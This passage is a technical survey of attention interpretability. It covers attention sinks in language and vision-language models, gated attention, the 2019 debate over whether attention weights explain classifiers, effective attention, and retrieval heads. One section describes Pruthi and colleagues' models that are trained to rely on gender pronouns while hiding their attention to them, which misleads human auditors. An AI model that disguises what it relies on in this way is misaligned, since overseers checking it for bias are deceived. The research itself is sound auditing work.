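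In a narrower experiment, Cunningham and Muça Cirone changed only the first token's value vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B. As they shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30, where the model has attention sinks, perplexity rose steadily. This suggests that the sink does more than absorb unused attention, since otherwise shrinking its already small value should have made little difference.

The sink token's value vector is small but has a consistent direction. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured value vectors in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The norm of the sink's value vector was typically 5 to 30% of the median in the same head. Its cosine with the value vectors of other tokens was about −0.1 to −0.2, so it pointed slightly against them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found a cosine of about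 −0.2 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Mudarisov and colleagues interpret the sink's contribution as a learned subtraction.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the subtraction counteracts an unwanted component in the head's output. Ordinary value vectors tend to point slightly in a common direction, so many small attention weights can add up to an unwanted output in that direction. When they set the sink's value to zero, the outputs of heads that had been producing small outputs shifted towards this common direction. This fits the proposal but doesn't show that the shift caused the rise in perplexity.

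The opposing direction also affects when a head writes least. One might expect the output to be shortest when the sink takes all the attention, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it can be shortest at a lower share. They approximate the length of the output as

‖o‖ ≈ √(α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²),

where α is the sink's attention weight and s is the length of its projected value. The other tokens' projected values have an attention-weighted average of length κ, and γ is the dot product of that average with the sink's value. When γ is negative, the sink cancels part of what the other tokens contribute. The minimum is at

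α = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + s²).

If s = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and the cosine between the two vectors is −0.2, then γ = −0.02. The output has length 0.20 with all the attention on the sink, a minimum of 0.17 at about 82%, and 0.25 at 50%. Under the formula, the minimum would still be below 100% attention on the sink if the two vectors were at right angles, because adding a little of the other tokens' content lengthens the output less than giving up some of the sink's own value shortens it. An opposing direction makes the dip deeper. The output would be shortest at exactly 100% only if the sink's value were zero or pointed sufficiently in the same direction as the others, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not observe.

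Chen and colleagues replaced the sink token with an average vector computed in advance, and the model performed as well as before. The sink can therefore matter without carrying anything specific to the text. The result suggests that its small vector acts as a bias, a fixed vector that the head adds in proportion to its attention to the sink. Replacing the vector with its average preserves this bias, which setting it to zero would remove.

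Whether a token contributes little also depends on the other tokens in the head. A sink with a short value vector can still make the largest contribution if the other tokens contribute almost nothing. Mudarisov and colleagues measured each token's contribution as the product of its attention weight and value norm. In about 60% of the heads of LLaMA-3.2-1B and 51% of those of Gemma-7B, the sink was the token that most often contributed the most.

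### Image sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model turns an image into a grid of image tokens and processes them together with text. Researchers often use attention maps to see which part of the image the model relied on for an answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten such models using V*, a set of questions about small details in large images. V* marks the location of the object each question is about, so researchers can check whether the attention falls on it.

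One study defined a visual sink as an image token outside the marked area that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention going to the image were spread evenly over its tokens. In seven of the ten models, between one and five such tokens received 24 to 81% of the image attention in the layer where sinks were strongest. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks almost unchanged.

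Each of these language models also has a text sink, usually the first token. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of visual sinks point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, relative to the average image key. To test this, they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key in four models, and those tokens then received 91 to 97% of the image attention. The language model appears to determine whether sinks form. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same image encoder but different language models, and their visual sinks receive 2% and 24% of the image attention, respectively.

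To compare attention with content, the researchers measured the combined contribution of the visual sinks in each head and divided its norm by the norm of the head's full output. They also compared the direction of the output with and without that contribution.

| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Sinks' contribution relative to output | Text sink's contribution relative to output | Cosine of output with and without sinks |
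|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the sinks receive 29 to 77% of the image attention but supply only 3 to 16% of the output norm. Removing their contribution rotates the output by at most about 11 degrees. Their value vectors are less than a tenth of the median length for image tokens and point in much the same direction as the text sink's value vector.

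The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest, because they have different denominators. The attention share is a fraction of attention to the image alone, while the output share is a fraction of the whole output, including contributions from the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink takes about 74% of the attention from the question. If that holds in the layer measured here, the visual sinks receive at most about 18% of all attention and supply 11% of the output norm. The text sink contributes substantially, supplying 38 to 66% of the output norm in these four models.

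Zhang and colleagues then removed the sinks by changing their keys. They shifted each sink's key along the text sink's direction until its component in that direction matched that of the median image key, and left all queries and values unchanged. The text sink's share of attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the object in question stayed about the same. In these four models, accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first output token stayed nearly the same. But the heat maps changed a great deal, and the most-attended image token, which had never been on the object, was on it in 16 to 72% of images after the edit.

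The edit did more harm in one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-2B, which lost 7 points of accuracy on V* and 13 to 14 points on another benchmark. Zhang and colleagues traced this to an early layer where the edit had created a new sink. Restricting the edit to the upper three-quarters of the layers restored V* accuracy.

The sinks did more harm to methods that rely on the attention map. Zhang and colleagues had models process the image region with the most attention a second time. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the original map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops chosen from the edited map.

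### Gemma-4 and other sinks that carry content

The Gemma-4 models concentrate attention similarly, but their visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the output. Ratios above 1 in the table mean that other contributions partly cancel those of the sinks. Removing the sinks' contribution changes the output's direction by about 48 degrees in Gemma-4-12B and almost 90 in Gemma-4-E2B.

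Most Gemma-4 layers let each position attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink. Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, to test whether the visual sinks take the text sink's place. The image's share of attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before it gained 37–49%, but little of that gain went to the text sink. Shrinking the image also removed detail, so the test changed two things at once.

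The evidence is strong that these sinks determine what the layers write, but much weaker that they determine Gemma-4's answers. The key edit changed Gemma-4-12B's output probabilities substantially on V* (a KL divergence of 0.53), but much less on two sets of high-resolution images (0.002 and 0.085). The researchers could not explain the difference. The edit also left the largest sinks mostly in place, so it was a weak test of removing them.

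Both kinds of sink can occur in one model, as Fesser and colleagues found in DINOv2, an image-only model. Some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value norms below 20% of the usual size. Others, which they call broadcast sinks, were mostly in deeper layers. These had ordinary value norms and added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to them.

They tested the distinction between small-valued sinks and broadcast sinks by changing the sinks' values and measuring the effect on the final layer. Setting the small-valued sinks to zero had little effect, but giving them the value of an ordinary token had a larger one. Removing the contribution of broadcast sinks changed the final layer noticeably. Replacing their values with those of other sinks had a much smaller effect than replacing them with those of ordinary tokens, which suggests that the sinks share much of their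 content.

Sinks with large values may also help detect false answers. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, calculated the average attention each token received from later tokens. They trained a simple classifier on the highest scores from every head to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. The classifier used only attention weights, but it relied most on sinks with large value norms. The first token usually had the highest score, while lower-ranked sinks were more often in the generated answer. Binkowski and colleagues note that the link with value norms is a correlation and does not hold in every layer, so it isn't evidence that these sinks cause the errors.

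### Models with gates or sink terms

If sinks form because every row must sum to 1, removing that requirement should make them unnecessary. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models remove it by learning a number b for each head and adding exp(b) to the softmax denominator, as if there were an extra position with score b and a value of zero. If the exponentials of the real scores add up to 10 and exp(b) is also 10, the real tokens receive half the attention and the rest has no effect. Miller's earlier proposal, from 2023, adds 1 to the denominator, which is the case b = 0.

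Gated attention keeps the softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. In a 2025 version by Qiu and colleagues, the model computes this number from the reading position, so it can reduce a head's output to near zero when that output isn't useful. This greatly reduces attention to the first token. Another version multiplies each value vector by a gate computed from that vector alone.

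Wang compared such designs in models of 10 million to 350 million parameters. A gate that depended only on the value did not remove the sink, but a mechanism controlled by the query did. This fits the account of sinks as a way for a head to do nothing, because whether there is anything to fetch depends on the query, which a gate computed from the source alone cannot take into account. Prediction improved only slightly. Adding a sink term like the one in gpt-oss reduced the loss by 0.0185 in the smallest models and by 0.0103 in the largest, where the standard error was 0.0084.

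In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the sinks with small values but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Registers, extra positions added to the input, took over most of the sink attention and developed both kinds of sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* states that it is still unclear how output gates suppress sinks in language models.

A gate on the values can also be counted as part of either the attention pattern or the value content. Wang shows that multiplying a source's value by a gate g gives the same output as multiplying its attention weight by g, renormalising the row, and then scaling the head's output. A heat map of the original attention weights, however, omits the gate. An output gate can also make the heat map misleading. In a standard model, a bright column at the first token is at least a hint that a head may be doing little, but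 a gated head can show a sharp pattern over meaningful words and still contribute little because its gate is almost closed.

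## Attention weights tested as explanations: text classifiers and later models

Attention sinks are one case where a large attention weight goes with a small contribution. A dispute over whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions began in 2019, before most of the research on sinks. By then, papers on text classifiers often printed heat maps of attention as evidence of which words a model had relied on.

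"Explanation" can mean at least three things here. A heat map of attention weights is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is predictive if the weights help predict something that researchers can check separately, such as which words are useful for the task or whether the model will make a mistake. It is causal if the model gave its answer because of where it attended. Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa.

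### Shuffled and replaced weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested BiLSTM classifiers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector h for each word. Each vector can include information from the entire text. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight α, and the classifier makes its prediction from the weighted sum of the vectors. With two possible labels, the prediction depends on one number,

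score = θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ),

where θ is a learned vector. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news stories, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about a text.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a word while the attention weights stay fixed, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared the attention ranking of the words with each measure's ranking using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

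For the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and labels. In a simpler classifier that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This is probably because a BiLSTM computes attention over vectors that already combine information from many words, while the heat map labels each vector with a single word.

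*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects that the Kendall correlation is noisy because it also depends on the order of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this. But the same noise should have weakened the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

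*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) instead compared attention with the mutual information between each hidden vector and the model's output, which measures how much the vector reveals about the output. The average correlation for a BiLSTM was 0.92, with the most-attended positions given more influence on the result. The two findings are compatible because attention can track how informative a hidden vector is and still be a poor guide to the importance of the word at that position.

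Jain and Wallace's second requirement was that very different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this, they first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, leaving the hidden vectors unchanged. For many texts, the median change in the prediction was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output probabilities by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69, and they often found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the model had attended mostly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave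 the same score.

The main exception was texts the model had labelled as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were strong evidence of the diagnosis. In the other cases, the prediction seems to have depended mainly on the content of the word vectors. If the BiLSTM has encoded "negative" in most of them, almost any weighting gives a negative result.

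### Removing the items with the most attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard, testing only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors represent. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews on IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, choosing among five or ten labels. Some models had one attention layer over all the words, while others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

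To remove an item, Serrano and Smith set its weight in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would have shrunk to a size the model had not encountered in training. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the two effects were often nearly equal, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In models that attended to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually left the label unchanged, partly because several sentences in a text can each be enough to determine it.

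Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the label changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on gradients, which measured how much a small increase in each attention weight would raise the model's confidence in its label.

To change the label, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more, in all 16 models that mixed information between words before attention. In ten of these models, it needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. With a recurrent network and one attention layer over all the words, changing the label often required removing a large share of the text, so neither ranking gave a short explanation.

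The results depended heavily on how much each model mixed information between words. Models that used convolutions, which combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, changed their labels after fewer removals. Models with no mixing needed fewer still, and their attention rankings were generally as good as the gradient rankings or better. Attention weights were therefore most informative about importance where each vector still represented one word.

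### Weights that a model can learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusions drawn from replacing the weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them, so a trained model might never produce the alternatives. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and keeping the score fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes only two linear equations, so the weights can still change in 177 independent directions.

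Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one. This answers the objection if the reader wants a plausible reason, since there can be several. But if very different weights would have produced the same answer, that answer doesn't show that the model needed to attend where it did.

They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets because a task that doesn't require attention is a poor test of attention as an explanation. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. On texts without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied considerably, which makes the alternative weights that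 Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

Next, they used the BiLSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, this classifier should do better with them than with equal weights. On all four remaining datasets, it did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself.

Finally, they trained an adversary, a second BiLSTM that had to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Its loss for each text was

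(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

where λ sets how strongly training favours different weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this had to find one set of parameters that worked across all the texts. The results below are F1 scores.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, BiLSTM's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
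|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversarial model whose attention weights diverged from the original model's by more than 0.4 on average and whose F1 score was about the same. For the same change in predictions, the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search, so Jain and Wallace's results had exaggerated how easy it is to change the weights.

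On three of the four datasets, however, the simple classifier did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. The diabetes comparison is weaker evidence because the adversary itself was less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.690. The IMDB comparison doesn't have this problem, because its adversary scored 0.905, slightly above the original model. With that adversary's weights, the simple classifier scored only 0.700.

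The IMDB result partly supports both sides. Ordinary training produced weights that identify useful words, so they were predictive in the sense above. But another model reached the same accuracy with weights that identify useful words badly, so a model's accuracy alone is no reason to trust its attention heat map.

### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further and trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training loss,

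−λ log(1 − m),

where m is the total attention on the chosen words. The penalty is zero if those words receive no attention, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1.

In the clearest test, researchers labelled biographies as male or female based only on their pronouns. With the pronouns removed, no model exceeded 73% accuracy. With them included, an ordinary BiLSTM placed 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns and reached 100% accuracy. When training penalized attention to the pronouns, that share fell to almost zero, but accuracy remained 100%.

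Pruthi and colleagues found the same in a transformer, BERT. They blocked attention between pronouns and other words in every layer. Only the classification marker, whose final vector determines the label, could attend to both groups, and the penalty applied to its attention. In the head where the marker attended most to the pronouns, their share of its attention fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

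The method did not always work. In a sentiment test that added an irrelevant sentence to each film review, the penalty reduced the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT's stayed above 90%.

The models used at least two workarounds. When Pruthi and colleagues set the BiLSTM's attention to the pronouns to zero after training, it still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, so it must have moved the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. A simpler model that doesn't mix information between words before attention fell to about 50% in the same test, so it was still using the pronouns despite their tiny weights. Training had compensated for those weights by making the pronouns' vectors much longer.

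In that simpler model, attention to the pronouns had fallen from 99.2% to 0.8%. A vector 124 times as long would fully offset this drop. Low attention to a long vector is the reverse of an attention sink. Correcting for vector length would reveal this workaround but not the BiLSTM's, because that model had moved the information to other positions.

The altered heat maps also convinced readers. Three graduate students looked at explanations from models that distinguished surgeons from physicians partly by gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, but none when they saw the altered attention. They rated the altered explanations 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Weights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's received 1.00, because they usually highlighted one uninformative word. The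 sample was tiny, but the three readers agreed almost perfectly.

Pruthi and colleagues extended the method to models that produce a sequence, where people often read attention as an alignment between input and output words. In a task that reversed a list of words, the correct source word originally received 94.1% of the attention. The penalty cut this to 0.01%, but accuracy was still 99.8%, compared with 88.1% for a model with equal attention weights. In some of the altered maps, attention fell one or two positions away from the correct word, which suggests that the recurrent network had moved that word's content there.

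The experiments show that low attention to a word can't prove that a model doesn't use it, which matters if an auditor relies on attention to check a model for bias. They don't show that ordinary heat maps are misleading, because these models were trained to hide their attention and ordinary models aren't.

### Why patterns in transformers are not unique

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Their attention comes just before the output, so replacing the weights changes only one weighted sum. In a transformer, changing a pattern in an early layer also changes the queries, keys and values of later layers. Weights may therefore be harder to replace in a transformer than they were for Jain and Wallace. Transformers also mix information between positions, and the effect of a weight still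 depends on the length and direction of the vector it multiplies.

Transformers also have a version of the freedom that Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised. Brunner and colleagues derived it for a single head. Suppose the head reads from n positions and its value vectors have d entries. Its output at one reading position is aT, where a is the row of n attention weights and T = XW_VW_O contains the projected value of each source. Adding a row of changes b to the weights leaves the output the same if

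bT = 0 and the entries of b sum to 0.

Because every value vector has d entries, T has rank at most d, and the first condition amounts to at most d independent equations. The second condition adds one more, so the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions while still meeting both conditions. The softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive.

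With d = 64, as in BERT, a text of 179 tokens leaves at least 114 directions in which the attention weights can change without changing the output vector. This is fewer than the 177 in a binary classifier, where the alternative weights must preserve only one number. At 65 tokens or fewer, the argument does not guarantee any such directions. The weights may also be unable to change much if almost all the attention is on one position.

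Different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a head has one-dimensional values, and three sources have projected values 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 1, although the first pattern emphasises the middle source and the second emphasises the outer two.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head generates its weights, an objection similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. The scores come from the product QKᵀ, whose rank is at most the length of the key vectors. Another pattern that would give the same output may therefore require scores that the head cannot produce. The paper finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on this length.

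Because different attention patterns can produce the same output, researchers cannot infer a head's pattern from its output, and the output alone is no evidence that the head had to attend as it did. Researchers can still record the actual pattern.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the pattern that has no influence on the output. They split each row of weights into a component that T maps to zero and a component at right angles to it, which they call effective attention. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both patterns have the same effective attention of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers still give an output of 1 but sum to only 0.6.

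In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and became less correlated as texts grew longer. The separator marker that BERT places after each sentence or passage receives a large share of ordinary attention in the middle layers. Effective attention had no such peak, which fits the view that these markers act as attention sinks.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested the idea on five language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT on each task and used a neural network to sort its attention maps by shape. Vertical stripes, where many positions attend to the same token, are mostly associated with BERT's markers. With effective attention, the share of maps with only vertical stripes fell by more than half in four of the five tasks. On a sentence-similarity task, it fell from 35.5% to 13.6%, while the share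 of maps with blocks, which may reflect relations within a sentence, rose from 4.0% to 36.0%. The fifth task, on the sentiment of single sentences, showed much smaller changes, and the share of maps with blocks fell slightly.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of map look different, but weaker evidence that effective attention gives a better explanation. Sun and Marasović did not remove the highlighted words to see whether the answers changed. The network that sorted the maps had learned from ordinary attention, which has no negative entries, while effective attention can have them. In one of the five datasets, Brunner and colleagues counted an average of 58 tokens per example, too few for the two kinds of attention to differ. Padding to a fixed length may therefore explain some of the difference there.

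Effective attention gave little weight to the separator but about as much as raw attention did to the classification marker. When Kobayashi and colleagues measured contributions by the length of the weighted value vectors, both markers contributed little. Computing effective attention is slow, since it needs a separate matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

A more basic objection is that the entries of effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) therefore proposes another projection, called efficient attention, which is also unique but keeps the weights a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues had considered adding such a constraint but thought the result would be hard to interpret, and suggested that negative entries might contain useful information.

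Effective attention also combines where a head attends with what its values contain, which an attention pattern is meant to keep separate. It is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that produces the head's output from its values. Because it depends only on the output and the values, two heads that attend to different places but have the same values and output have the same effective attention. It may help show what the values contribute, but it no longer shows where the head attended.

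### Evidence against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map of them doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Suppose a classifier reads "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" and gives "dull" a weight of 0.5, "superb" 0.4, and the other words the remaining 0.1. If θ · h is −1 for "dull", 2 for "superb" and 0 for the others, the score is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. The prediction is positive, but "dull", the darkest word on the heat map, is evidence against it. Removing "dull" and rescaling the remaining weights would raise the score to 1.6.

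The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are a trained example, since they attend to the correct name and lower its logit.

The 2019 tests handled this problem differently. Jain and Wallace measured importance by the absolute value of the gradient and the size of the change in output, so a word that strongly opposed the prediction counted as important. Their correlations would not have shown whether attention favored words that opposed the prediction. In Serrano and Smith's test, removing an opposing item would usually strengthen the existing prediction and delay a change of label. Their gradient ranking takes the sign into account and places opposing items last, which may partly explain why it did better than the attention ranking.

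Including the direction of the content solves the problem for a single layer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, which multiplies a weight based on the match between query and key, the token's value vector, and the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to the attention output. It then sets negative results to zero. In the example, this would keep "superb" in the heat map but remove "dull", so a reader would not learn that the model had found evidence on both sides.

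### Tests on recent models

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust attention maps in current models, and newer studies use "explanation" in different senses. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues tried to find heads that link specific words to more general ones, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". They abandoned the approach after testing its assumption that each position still represents its original token.

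By the middle layers, the vectors at each position had become much less similar to the original token embeddings. Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. If the maps look reasonable even with scrambled input, their appearance is weak evidence of what the model is doing.

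The result about token identity is less convincing. A falling cosine similarity shows that the vector has changed direction, but the vector may still carry information about the token. Brunner and colleagues could still recover most tokens from BERT's last layer, which suggests that a token label on a heat map is incomplete rather than meaningless. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for their two attention tests, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

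*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests whether attention predicts when a language model will disobey an instruction not to use a particular word. Among the prompts that most strongly invited the word, failures did not show more attention to the forbidden word or less to "Do not". The word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both.

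These averages therefore do not predict whether the model will obey. But because they cover all heads, they could miss a difference in a few. A large change in GPT-2 small's three name movers, for example, would barely affect the average over all its heads. The averages also do not show whether the heads read different content from the instruction when the model obeys, and the paper cautions that attention weights are a routing signal rather than a direct measure of the information used.

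Some applied work still offers attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case and highlights the sentences that receive the most attention. The paper defends this approach with Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be the only one. It also tests the highlighted sentences by removing them and measuring how the predictions change. This causal test is more useful than a plausible heat map alone, but it does not establish that attention is the reason those sentences matter.

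Huang and Chan address a different problem with removal tests, which is that a method can do better simply because its scores are larger. In one such test, each token's score is the probability of keeping it, and a good explanation should preserve the output. A method with higher scores keeps more of the text and may preserve the output better for that reason alone. Unscaled attention weights over 100 tokens average 0.01, so the test would keep about one token, while a method with an average score of 0.5 would keep about 50.

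Their solution raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have an average of 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with an average of 0.53. The order of the scores stays the same, but different methods now keep the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan applied the corrected tests to Llama and Mistral language models. Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed high-scoring tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

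They also run each test in two ways, either letting the model recompute its attention patterns after the removal or freezing the patterns from the original text. The choice can affect which words appear important. In GPT-2's name task, the second "John" matters mostly because it steers the name movers towards "Mary". If the patterns were frozen, those heads would still attend to "Mary" after the second "John" was removed, and the test would miss much of that word's effect.

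## Retrieval heads: selected by where they look or by what they write

Researchers use attention weights to rank both words and heads. The best-known example of ranking heads is the search for retrieval heads, which bring information from somewhere in a long text to the position where the model writes its answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these heads by comparing where they attend with the tokens the model generates. A later method selects heads by what they write into the residual stream and finds heads that the attention-based score misses.

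### Counting copied tokens

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a short passage (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle, for example, recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best activity in San Francisco.

They then checked every head at each token of the model's answer. A head counts as copying a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is generating. The retrieval score is

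(needle tokens that the head copied) / (all tokens in the needle).

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

In models from four families, with 6 to 34 billion parameters, about 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored exactly 0. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues reported that only 0.1 to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5.

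Wu and colleagues found that masking these few heads hurt performance much more than masking random heads. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long texts, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6 with the top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With 50 retrieval heads masked, every model tested scored below 50. On questions about news articles, Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 score, which here measures overlap with the correct answer, fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with 100, but stayed above 55 with random heads masked.

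Masking random heads for comparison can also lower accuracy. When the same model worked through school mathematics problems step by step, masking 100 retrieval heads cut its accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, and masking 100 random heads cut it to 21.3%.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found a similar effect in a 51-million-parameter model that had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Xu selected four heads that attended to the code word and whose output varied strongly with the prompt. Removing them reduced accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. When the answer is a literal copy, attention is a good guide to which heads matter.

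Retrieval scores also change little with further training. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between the scores in three base models and those in versions of them trained for long texts, chat or a mixture-of-experts design. The score doesn't measure a head's output, so this is evidence that the heads still attend to the same places, but not that they still write the same content.

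### What the retrieval score misses

The retrieval score does not measure the OV circuit. This rarely matters in a literal needle test, because a head that attends to the token the model is about to generate tends to raise that token's logit. But a head like GPT-2's negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, could get a high score.

The larger problem is with answers that depend on a passage's meaning. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question asks who has been to Paris. As the model generates "Yuki", a head might attend mostly to "Tower" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki". The head gets no credit because the attended token differs from the generated one. Earlier layers may already have moved information about Yuki to the position of "Tower", which is how the head can get the name from there.

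*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a strict copying test may miss heads involved in paraphrasing or reasoning over a passage. Wu and colleagues argue that the heads they found do more than copy. They asked a model to paraphrase a sentence about the "Whispering Forest of Lunthera". The paraphrase kept most of the content when they masked 100 random heads, but the model produced near-nonsense about the "Lunthara Woods" when they masked 100 retrieval heads.

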